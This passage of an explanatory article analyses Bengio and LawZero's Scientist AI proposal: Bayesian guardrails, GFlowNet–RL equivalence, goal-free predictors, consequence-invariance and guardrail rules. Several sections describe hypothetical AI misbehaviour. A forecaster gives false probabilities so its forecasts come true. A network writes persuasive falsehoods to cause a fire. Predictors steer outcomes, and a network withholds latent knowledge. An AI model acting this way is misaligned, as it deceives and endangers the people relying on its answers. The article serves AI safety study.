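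All these bounds assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, that the set of theories is countable, and that the guardrail has the exact posterior. The paper uses a coin to show what can happen when the first assumption fails. If the coin is fair but the only two theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by equal amounts, the posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other.

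*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an online forum, argues that this assumption begs the question. To know that the list contains an accurate theory of everything relevant to harm, one would first have to know that the system's model of the world is adequate, and the bound was supposed to make that check unnecessary. The objection is strong for a system that has to deal with the whole world. When the true theory is missing, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it, but a theory can fit past observations well and still be wrong about a harm that has never occurred. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise treat whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

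### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several levers and receives a random reward. Each of the ten levers had ten on-or-off features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward, and all 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start. The agent favoured levers from which it expected high rewards, and every reward gave it evidence about the hidden list.

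The machine exploded, ending the game, if a single reward exceeded a threshold. The researchers set that threshold at the average reward one would expect from the best lever, so the most profitable levers were also the most likely to cause an explosion. A game lasted at most 25 turns. Before each turn, a guardrail removed the levers whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit, and the game ended if it removed them all.

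The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games. Three used the cautious theory, the worst theory in the credible set and the posterior average, while a "cheating" guardrail used the true theory. With the posterior average, there were no explosions at low risk limits. At higher limits, the machine exploded often, and the agent generally earned less than it did with the cheating guardrail. Even the cheating guardrail had frequent explosions at a limit of 10%, because small risks accumulate over many turns. If every turn carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%.

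With α near 1, the credible-set guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. With α near 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as restrictive as the credible set with a low α.

The formal guarantee applies only at small, restrictive values of α. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001. At larger values, the credible set overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe levers. For levers with a true explosion risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. In this game, using the worst case therefore had no clear advantage over using the average, except at settings that prevented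 the agent from doing much.

The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. It also leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates. This problem did not arise in the game because the guardrails calculated their probabilities exactly.

### Uncertainty without sampling

The bandit study supports the claim that a guardrail should consider many theories, but it doesn't support sampling them. There were only 1,024 lists, so the guardrails could go through every one. The cautious-theory guardrail is even further from sampling because it searches for the single theory that maximizes a score. Hard optimization does little damage here, since the score rewards pessimism and an error is likely to result in an unnecessary refusal. The objection is therefore that the Bayesian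 approach is cautious because it represents uncertainty, and that sampling is incidental.

Later work strengthens the objection. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an idealized agent that nearly always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all its theories of the environment. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a huge loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If the possible loss is 99 and the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward, a 2% chance of a permanent loss is enough to trigger the handover (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1).

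Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, while asking for help less and less often. They also prove that it will not bring about any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Like the oracle bounds, the proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's theories. An earlier design by Cohen and Marcus Hutter took the worst case over several models of the world, but this agent only averages over its theories, and it is cautious even though it maximizes reward.

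A guardrail can also weigh rival interpretations without a posterior. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a language model to set out the strongest plausible harmless and harmful readings of a user's request before it decides whether the request is safe. The model's reasoning therefore always includes a harmful reading, even an unlikely one that a small random sample might miss. But the model produces only one reading of each kind and does not assign them posterior weights.

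The best reply to the objection is that sampling is the only tractable way to cover all the plausible theories. A computer can check 1,024 lists, but there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a useful theory of the world would be much longer. To make its methods practical, the bandit study itself proposes training networks to approximate the posterior, as GFlowNets do, and finding the cautious theory by sampling at a low temperature, which concentrates the draws on the highest-scoring theories.

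"Only" is probably too strong. Bengio's 2024 post also considers a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts serious harm, which his collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore. Such a proof could rule out whole regions of theories at once, without sampling any of them. The 2026 Predictor can also answer a question directly, without sampling when it answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be highly confident when the true posterior is not.

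A network that answers directly still has to learn the right average, and the 2025 plan is to train it on artificial data generated from sampled theories. The sampling then happens during training instead of when a question is asked. If the sampler never found a dangerous theory, that theory will be missing from the artificial data, and the network's answer may be as overconfident as one based on a single theory.

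On this reply, then, sampling is a practical way to find and weigh theories, and the design's caution depends on how well the sampler covers them. This does not show that only a Bayesian sampler can provide that coverage. Bengio and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that some "entropy-regularized" versions of ordinary training objectives, which add a reward for keeping choices spread out, also push a network to cover all the plausible hypotheses. By their account, a maximizer modified in this way could be cautious for the same reason.

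## The view that sampling is optimization with an entropy bonus

A proportional sampler is itself a maximizer with a bonus for spread-out choices, the kind of bonus that may make a maximizer cautious. It maximizes the expected logarithm of the reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The implications for safety are less clear.

### The identity for two options and for many

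Suppose option A has a reward of 3 and option B has a reward of 1, and a system chooses A with probability p. Using natural logarithms, its expected log reward is p × log 3 + (1 − p) × log 1, and its entropy is −p × log p − (1 − p) × log (1 − p). Entropy is zero when the system always makes the same choice and highest when it is equally likely to choose A or B.

| Chance of choosing A | Expected log reward | Entropy | Total |
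|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.325 | 1.314 |
| 75% | 0.824 | 0.562 | 1.386 |
| 50% | 0.549 | 0.693 | 1.242 |

A system that maximized only reward would always choose A. With the entropy bonus added, the best policy is to choose A with probability 75%, which is A's share of the total reward.

The same holds for any number of options. Write R for an option's reward, p for the probability of choosing it, Z for the sum of all the rewards, and t for the option's share, R ÷ Z. Each option adds p × log R to the expected log reward and −p × log p to the entropy, or p × log (R/p) altogether. Since R is Z × t, and the probabilities sum to one,

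total = log Z + the sum of p × log (t/p)

The logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Each term p × log (t/p) is therefore at most p × (t/p − 1), which is t − p. These differences add up to zero because the shares and the probabilities both sum to one. So the total never exceeds log Z, and it equals log Z only when every option's probability equals its share of the reward.

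The amount by which a distribution falls short of log Z is its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the target, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Physicists call the optimal distribution a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, here with a temperature of one. If the entropy is weighted λ times as heavily as the log reward, the temperature is λ, and the optimal probabilities are proportional to the reward raised to the power 1/λ. At a temperature of one half, the rewards of 3 and 1 act like 9 and 1, so the system chooses A 90% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing A approaches 100%, and sampling becomes reward maximization. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) uses this limit to recover ordinary reinforcement learning.

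### The Bayesian version

When the reward is prior times likelihood, its logarithm is the sum of the log prior and the log likelihood. The total then has three parts: the expected log likelihood, the expected log prior and the entropy. The last two add up to minus the KL divergence from the prior, so the posterior is the distribution that maximizes

expected log likelihood − KL divergence from the prior

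The first term rewards theories that fit the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. If the prior gives every theory the same probability, applying this penalty is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

To check this on the laboratory's compound, suppose the staff consider only two theories, that it never ignites (prior ⅔) and that it ignites half the time (prior ⅓). The three tests without a fire have a likelihood of 1 under the first theory and ⅛ under the second. If the staff keep their prior, the penalty is zero and the expected log likelihood is ⅓ × log ⅛, so the total is −0.693. If they put all their belief in the first theory, the expected log likelihood is zero and the penalty is log 1.5, so the total is −0.405. The posterior gives the first theory a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Its expected log likelihood is −0.122 and its penalty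 is 0.223, so its total is −0.345, which is higher than the other two.

Removing the entropy term while keeping the log prior turns sampling into best-theory choice. With all three of the laboratory's theories, this leaves only the never-ignites theory and puts the risk of fire at zero. Reducing the whole KL penalty almost to nothing instead eliminates only the half-the-time theory, which fits the data worse than the others. The other two keep their odds of four to one, and the risk stays at 20%. The staff's overconfidence therefore came specifically from losing the entropy term.

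### Correcting for several routes to one object

A GFlowNet makes a series of choices, so the comparable maximizer also acts step by step. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning does this, adding a bonus at each step for the entropy of that step's choice. If only the choices are random, these bonuses add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole route. By the identity, the best policy then draws each *route* in proportion to the reward at its end, so objects with more routes are drawn too often relative to those with fewer.

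*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) illustrates this with small molecules built from fragments. Of three possible molecules, two can be built in only one way, and the third can be built in two ways because its fragments can be added in either order. If all three have the same reward, the policy makes the third molecule half the time instead of one-third of the time, because the entropy bonus rewards varying the order of assembly as well as the product.

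Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to remove this bias by adding the logarithm of the backward probability to the reward at every step. For the third molecule, with two equally likely ways of tracing it back, this adds log ½, or −0.693, to each route. This penalty cancels the entropy bonus of log 2, or 0.693, for choosing evenly between the two routes. Each of these routes now has half the weight of a route to one of the other molecules, so all three molecules come up equally often. The method also works when the backward probabilities are unequal, because they sum to one across the routes to an object.

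In the notation of the trajectory balance condition, the corrected reward for a whole route is log R + log B. The identity then makes the best policy's route probability, F, proportional to R × B, which means that

Z × F = R × B

This is the trajectory balance condition, so a GFlowNet with zero loss on every route is an optimal policy for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with the corrected reward and a temperature of one.

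Tiapkin and colleagues also proved that the highest expected total from any unfinished object onward is the logarithm of the flow through that object. A suboptimal policy's expected total from the start falls short of log Z by the KL divergence between its distribution over routes and the target's. The divergence between the two distributions over finished objects is never larger than this, so a policy that is close to optimal for the reinforcement-learning problem is also an accurate sampler.

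Earlier GFlowNet research had concluded that the two methods coincide only when each object can be reached by only one route, and had found that reinforcement learning did poorly in the founding experiments. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute part of this poor performance to the setup. PPO ran with an entropy weight below one, and neither it nor the other reinforcement-learning baseline received the path correction, so both converged to the wrong distribution. With the correction, the reinforcement-learning algorithm Munchausen DQN matched the target on grids faster than three GFlowNet losses did when all used the same fixed backward policy. When the GFlowNets could learn their backward policies, one of them sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN.

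The match extends to the training methods. Deleu and colleagues proved that the trajectory balance loss is a constant multiple of the loss of Path Consistency Learning, a 2017 reinforcement-learning algorithm that predates GFlowNets. They compared the two on evolutionary trees for six sets of biological sequences, measuring the correlation between the log probability of drawing a tree and the tree's score. The two methods' correlations differed by at most 0.04, and by less than 0.001 on two of the datasets. They also proved that the loss behind the 2022 experiments on causal graphs matches that of a variant of soft Q-learning, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the Scientist AI project, is one of the paper's five authors.

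A later result covers fine-tuning, which is LawZero's short-term plan. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a GFlowNet loss for fine-tuning an existing model is equivalent to a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. This is the step-by-step form of the Bayesian identity, with the original model as the prior, and the merits of this approach depend on whether that model is a good starting point. The paper that introduced the loss included an example that favoured it over reinforcement learning. When Deleu, Nouri and colleagues repeated that example, methods with a KL penalty performed comparably.

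### A difference of degree

On the sceptical view, a maximizer and a proportional sampler are the same kind of system with different weights on the entropy, and the temperature is that weight. When one option has a reward of 1,000 and a million others have a reward of 1, a sampler at a temperature of one picks the special option about 0.1% of the time. At a temperature of one half, the rewards are squared, so the special option counts for one million and the sampler picks it half the time. At one third, it picks it 99.9% of the time. If that high reward comes from a flaw in the score, a modest change in temperature is enough to turn a system that nearly always avoids the flaw into one that nearly always exploits it.

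A temperature of one is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. As Tiapkin and colleagues point out, halving the weight on the entropy has the same effect as doubling every log reward. Rewards of 10 and 9 gave the better of two policies 53% of the draws. Suppose those numbers are people's ratings of two plans. If the designer instead sets the reward to *e* raised to the power of the rating, the sampler picks the better plan 73% of the time. If the designer multiplies the rating by five before exponentiating, the sampler picks the better plan more than 99% of the time. All three systems sample in exact proportion to reward. Any safety from sampling must therefore come from the size of the entropy term relative to the log reward, and from the choice of reward.

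This argument is strong for plans, since nothing determines the right scale for a plan's reward. It is weaker for theories. If one theory gives the data twice the probability that another does, Bayes' rule doubles its odds relative to the other. Squaring the rewards would produce a distribution that is no longer the posterior. A designer can still sharpen the sampler, as GFlowNet researchers often do, but the result is not the system that the Scientist AI papers describe.

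*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (which first appeared as *Rectifying Reinforcement Learning for Reward Matching*) produces the same sampler with a random-policy method that looks much less like optimization. Reinforcement learning usually alternates between *evaluation*, which estimates how much reward a policy earns, and *improvement*, which changes the policy to earn more. The random-policy method needs only evaluation.

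In the dying plant example, the rewards are 1 for drought, 3 for pests and 6 for both. The method multiplies each reward by the number of choices at every step of the route and divides it by the number of ways to undo each step, so the rewards become 4, 12 and 12. A policy that chooses each option with equal probability then earns an average of 8 if it starts with drought and 12 if it starts with pests. The ratio of 8 to 12 gives the first-step probabilities that the GFlowNet had to learn, 0.4 and 0.6. The averages after the second step also give the correct remaining probabilities.

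The method is exact if every object has one route, or if the multiplier is the same for all routes to the same point. The plant example meets this condition, but the grid from the founding experiments does not, because fewer moves are available at its edges. Where the method is exact, training never changes a policy to earn more reward, but the finished sampler behaves just like one trained by entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. If the objects were plans and the highest rewards went to harmful ones, both samplers would produce harmful plans equally often.

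### Does the equivalence prove too much?

Every probability distribution maximizes some entropy-regularized objective. One such objective uses the distribution's own probabilities as the rewards. These sum to one, so log Z is zero, and by the identity the distribution scores zero while every other distribution scores lower. A loaded die that lands on six half the time is in this sense an optimizer, with a reward of ½ for six and ⅒ for each other face, but this does not mean that the die wants to land on six. The identity alone therefore cannot show that a sampler is dangerous or that it is an agent.

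*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) likewise argues that any measure of agency has to avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes some utility function tailored to its behaviour. The paper's own measure avoids this by letting researchers assess how well a system's behaviour serves goals about chosen variables that exclude its own actions. The measure is zero if the system cannot influence those variables.

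The theorems about GFlowNets do establish more than the example of the die. The designer of a GFlowNet sets the reward first and training adjusts the network to fit it, whereas the die's reward is worked out afterwards from how it lands. This makes the equivalence useful for predicting what can go wrong with a GFlowNet. As in reinforcement learning, a flaw in the reward will carry over into the samples, and a network that explores badly will miss rewards. Deleu and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest borrowing exploration methods from reinforcement learning.

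But the "environment" in these theorems is very small. Its states are unfinished objects, its actions add pieces to them, and each action has a completely predictable effect. Deleu and colleagues note that their results apply only to such environments, and that researchers have not agreed on how to extend GFlowNets to uncertain ones when an object can be built in several ways. For a sampler of theories, the states are partly written theories. The trained network produces some finished theories more often than others, but the theorems do not imply that it favours any outcome outside the text it writes.

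The sampler is an agent in the worrying sense only if its reward concerns outcomes in the world. Suppose the laboratory trains two networks with the same loss, both at a temperature of one. The first is rewarded for theories that fit the three recorded tests. Its output can't change those results, so it can score higher only by writing a simpler or better-fitting theory. The second is rewarded if the large batch catches fire after the staff read its report. A report that persuades them to heat the batch now scores well even if it is false. If the persuasive falsehood has a reward of 9 and the truth has a reward of 1, the second network writes the falsehood 90% of the time, and the entropy bonus makes it write the truth only the other 10%.

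Removing the entropy term from the first network's objective would make the network overconfident, and the staff might burn the building down by relying on its single theory, but the network would still gain nothing from the fire. The two changes therefore create different dangers, and a larger entropy bonus directly remedies only the overconfidence.

The 2026 design also restricts the reward. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the exact posterior, and they forbid any training signal that favours a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. For example, training can penalize the Predictor for misjudging the chance of a fire, but not for giving an answer that causes one. This rules out reinforcement learning with a reward for future states of the world, but still allows some uses of reinforcement-learning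 algorithms. Path Consistency Learning, given prior times likelihood as its reward and the correction for multiple routes, would train the same sampler of theories as a GFlowNet, and its reward would still depend only on data already recorded.

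## The view that safety comes from having no goals

The laboratory's two report-writing networks sampled in exactly the same way, but only the one rewarded for the fire had an incentive to lie. The third view holds that this difference in incentives is what matters for safety. The Scientist AI is safe if it has no goals, and sampling is one of several ways to calculate its answers. The best evidence for this view is that most of the safety argument in Bengio's own papers does not depend on sampling.

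### Three pillars of agency

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take, which determine its power to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity for preferences, which Bengio and colleagues describe as breaking a symmetry. The rules of chess don't make a win for White better than a win for Black, so a program that plays to win as White has to get that preference from somewhere else.

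Proponents of the Scientist AI argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act) to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such risks. The Scientist AI has to be intelligent to be useful, so the design removes goals and reduces affordances to a single action, giving a probability. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes the aim as a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own".

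The limit on affordances is the weaker of the two measures. Even a system that only outputs numbers can affect the world, because people act on its answers, and a guardrail's outputs determine which actions go ahead. Safety therefore depends mostly on removing goals.

### Safeguards in the 2025 design

The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset under a fixed prior, so it can lower its training loss only by changing its own parameters, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent can raise its score by changing the world. This restriction is the first safeguard against goals, and probably the most important.

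The second is that every question has one correct answer. If two answers had the same loss, a hidden process inside the network could pick the one whose effects it favoured. Bengio and colleagues identify one exception, which is a question that assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero and any answer fits. For example, if the laboratory's records prove that all three samples survived, the network could give any number for the risk of fire "given that the second sample exploded", so a guardrail should refuse the question.

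The system's lack of memory between queries is another safeguard, because an agent needs a lasting record of its goal and situation. Feeding earlier results into the next question easily undoes this safeguard. The wording of a question might also reveal enough about the system's situation for a hidden agent to reconstruct what it needs.

Finally, users can ask *counterfactual* questions, such as who would win an election if nobody read the forecast, rather than who will win. The forecast then cannot come true by swaying voters. People will still read it, so the 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of the Scientist AI estimate the harm of releasing the forecast, without changing it.

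None of these safeguards requires sampling, and the paper warns that sampling can be a hazard. If a user asks for plans of action, sampling the most probable plans might mimic reward maximization even though no formal reward exists. The paper does list the Bayesian world model, which keeps several hypotheses, among the differences between the Scientist AI and an agent trained in a simulation. But a system that keeps several hypotheses can still be an agent. Ebtekar and Cohen's cautious agent averages over all its theories and still maximizes reward.

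### Telling claims from facts

A system can also acquire goals by imitation. Human writing is full of people who flatter, deceive and try to stay alive, and a network that learns to continue such writing may learn to do the same. The 2026 paper proposes *epistemic contextualization* to prevent this, which sorts every training record into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved results become factual statements. By default, everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

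Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Predictor learns as fact only that the Society made this claim in 2025, and has to infer from the rest of the data whether the claim is true.

Suppose the laboratory staff think a compound is as likely as not to be fireproof, and then read in the supplier's brochure that it is. The supplier would certainly print the claim if it were true, and would print it 60% of the time if it were false, so the brochure raises the probability only from 50% to 62.5% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3)). An independent inspector then makes the same claim, and would do so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. This raises the probability from 62.5% to about 94%. Each record has to name its source because the same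 claim is stronger evidence from the inspector than from the supplier.

Whenever a record shows somebody asserting a claim, the design requires the explanations considered in training to include the possibility that the claim is true. This is meant to make the Predictor learn whether claims are true as well as who makes them. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to dominate the best explanations because one fact can account for many reports. For example, if a compound burns, that explains why chemists in several countries independently wrote that it does. They present this as an assumption to test, and it may fail where the reports are not independent. If all the chemists copied the same textbook, the textbook would explain their agreement just as well.

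The border between the two kinds of record is also unclear. The 2026 paper treats published scientific theories as claims, yet it gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Both statements are true, but someone has to decide which other statements to record as facts. A false statement recorded as a fact does more damage than one recorded as a claim, because the posterior takes facts as given and later evidence can't lower their probability.

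### An honest target

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior an honest target because the prior and the data fix the answer, with no separate step for deciding what to report. An employee, by contrast, can believe that the risk of fire is 20% and tell a nervous manager that it is 5%. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad.

An honest target is not enough if training also rewards something else, so the 2026 paper bans training signals that depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The ban applies to the loss, the network's update rule and the choice of which saved version to use. A company would violate it by trying out two versions for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might have earned its record by influencing events.

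LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to forecast the team's results. The player can forecast accurately by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Under the ban, a Predictor can still influence what it forecasts, but it gets no reward for doing so.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and the Guardrail depends on this. The design treats the release of an answer as an *intervention*, a change imposed from outside. Staff who learn that an honest system put the risk of fire at 2% have some evidence that the compound is safe, but they would learn nothing about the compound by imagining that someone forced the system to display 2%. The forced display could still make readers less careful. When the Predictor forecasts the effects of such an intervention, it must therefore change its beliefs about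 the future but not about the past. If training includes these imagined releases, it must not use their effects as a signal for adjusting the answer.

### Shuffling the future

A list of banned signals might miss something, so Bengio and colleagues also define *consequence-invariance* mathematically. The definition builds on the 2025 idea that a goal breaks a symmetry. It uses *shuffles*, which rearrange the possible worlds under two conditions: every world keeps its past, and every event moves to one with the same prior probability. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers, so that

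Q(shuffled Y given shuffled X) = Q(Y given X)

where Q is the probability that the Predictor assigns.

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Anna or Ben heats the large batch. The prior gives a probability of 0.3 to "the samples survive and Anna heats the batch" and 0.2 to "a sample catches fire and Anna heats the batch", with the same probabilities for Ben. Swapping Anna and Ben is a valid shuffle because it doesn't change the sample tests and preserves every probability. Once the samples have survived, the posterior gives each person a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half. A Predictor that put Anna's chance at 70% would fail the test, because it would give a different answer to the same question about Ben.

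The posterior passes for every shuffle, and the proof takes one line. Write D for the data, P₀ for the prior and s for the shuffle. The posterior probability of sY given sX is then

P₀(sX and sY and D) ÷ P₀(sX and D) = P₀(X and Y and D) ÷ P₀(X and D)

The two sides are equal because the shuffle does not move D, which lies in the past, or change the prior probability of any event. The right-hand side is the posterior probability of Y given X.

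A half-trained Predictor will nearly always fail the requirement, because random errors are rarely symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to training. The loss has to be the same for a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart, and the update rule has to treat the two alike. They argue that a loss rewarding a Predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would violate the requirement, because swapping the futures would change the score.

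The definition covers only preferences between futures that are interchangeable under the prior. If the evidence makes a fire less likely than no fire, no shuffle can simply swap the two, so the test may not detect a Predictor that slightly favours one of them. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the requirement is difficult to check by observing a system's answers, and that they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the informal ban.

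### A forecast that moves what it predicts

Bengio and colleagues test the definition on a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right. Once released, the forecast becomes the actual chance, limited to between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once released, so accuracy alone does not stop the Predictor from steering the number.

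The shuffle here swaps left and right, in both the positions and the forecasts. It is valid because the prior gives forecasts of 75% and 25% equal probability. A consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts at any position and its mirror image must therefore add up to 100%. Zero is its own mirror image, so the forecast there must be 50%.

| Strategy | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 3 | Sum | Passes the mirror test |
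|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards 5 | 75% | 75% | 150% | No |
| Steer towards 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | 25% | 75% | 100% | Yes |

To steer towards 5, the Predictor has to push right at both −3 and 3, which the mirror rules out. It can still steer towards zero, because the mirror leaves zero where it is, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The last row shows a second gap, where a Predictor drives the number ever further from zero on whichever side it starts.

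A different shuffle may rule out behaviour that the mirror allows. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and a random offset makes each one an equally likely starting point. Shuffles can rotate this ring, so the Predictor has to make the same forecast at every position and cannot steer towards any of them. Protection in the real world would depend on how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's language can describe them. The 2026 paper does not analyse this, so its examples show how the definition works but not how much it would rule out in practice.

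### The Guardrail rule and the Scaffold

The Predictor has no preference for avoiding harm either. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, the Guardrail estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, both if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The Guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

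In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, the log-odds rise by 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. The user gets no answer if the threshold for this increase is 1.

Log-odds make the rule strict about small risks and lenient about large ones. With the same threshold, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 1% (an increase of 2.3) but release one that raised it from 40% to 60% (an increase of 0.8). Fifty answers that each added 0.1 to the log-odds would all stay below the threshold, but together they could raise the risk from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the risk from the whole series of answers. Their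 safety argument assumes that a Guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, which they say designers must check or assume for each use. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, which may not be true in an emergency.

The Guardrail deliberately considers consequences, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this does not bring back what the training rules removed, because the concern for consequences is in the Scaffold and not in the Predictor. The Scaffold is ordinary code, and every choice it makes has to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a rule that blocks answers above a threshold. If training had taught the Predictor to avoid harm, that preference would be somewhere in its parameters and might distort the estimates that the rule relies on.

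Under this division of labour, the absence of goals is not enough for safety, because the Guardrail also needs the Predictor to be accurate. A Predictor that answers 50% to every question is consequence-invariant, but a Guardrail that used it would give the same probability of harm whether the Scaffold released an answer or withheld it. The increase in probability would always be zero, so the Guardrail would never block a dangerous answer at any threshold above zero.

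### What is left for sampling to do

Sampling also serves to improve accuracy. The Predictor can answer a question directly, but Bengio and colleagues expect such intuitive answers to be inconsistent at times and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Averaging over statements sampled from the Explainer, as in the proof sketch example, is meant to correct this, and the system can repeat the process with several sets of statements. During training, the same process teaches the Predictor about things nobody has observed directly, such as whether a claim is true.

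Suppose a machine has one of three faults, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these faults make it overheat with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 90%, respectively. The overall chance of overheating is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.18, or 35%. If the Predictor's direct answer is 50%, at least one of its estimates is wrong. The 2026 training objective penalizes this kind of inconsistency.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether current language models pass this check without such training. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as a machine's inspection log, and asked in separate prompts for the overall probability and for each part of the average. The overall probability differed from the average calculated from the parts by a mean of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies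 that persisted when he reworded the questions.

Where the two answers differed widely, their average was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but the direct answers had smaller errors for Haiku and DeepSeek. The size of the disagreement was more useful than the average, because larger disagreements went with larger errors in all seven models. A guardrail could therefore treat a large disagreement as a reason for caution, even when nobody knows the right answer. The study tested only part of the Explainer's task, because Potash specified the possible hidden causes, whereas the Explainer would have to think of them.

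Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a "computational-efficiency device", and it is not part of the definition of consequence-invariance. A designer who found a better way to approximate the posterior could drop the Explainer without giving the Predictor any new incentive to steer events. But even a perfect Explainer would not make a Predictor safe if it were rewarded for causing fires, and would probably make it better at causing them.

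### Would an accurate predictor want a predictable world?

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider an objection to this view. An AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its forecasts would have a goal, and it could pursue that goal by making the world more predictable.

Such a forecaster might also give a false probability. Suppose the staff ask for the chance that each of two methods of processing the compound will succeed, then use the method with the higher forecast. The first method works 60% of the time and the second 5%. If the forecaster gives accurate probabilities, the staff choose the first method, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it instead puts the first method's chance at zero, the staff choose the second, and its expected error falls to 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Nobody discovers that the forecast was false, because nobody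 tries the first method. Asking about each method separately does not solve the problem, because the answers still determine which one the staff test.

The reply is that the Scientist AI never receives such a score. Its training compares its answers only with a target determined by the prior and existing records. Bengio and colleagues allow records of what happened after an answer to be used only in a new training run on a larger dataset, where they count as ordinary observations. Within a run, the lie about the first method moves the Predictor further from the posterior and raises its loss.

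This argument answers the charge that training would reward steering, but it is less convincing against the possibility that a network develops a general drive for accuracy during training and pursues it after release. The rules restrict what training rewards, but a network may also learn something that was not rewarded. The 2026 paper's bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor is meant to cover that possibility.

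### Knowledge that the network does not reveal

A network can also give misleading answers if its outputs leave out information it has learned. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described this problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*, in 2021. Suppose a network trains on inspectors' reports and learns to recognize dangerous compounds from faint patterns that the inspectors overlook. If training rewards it for matching the inspectors' judgments, it may still label those compounds safe.

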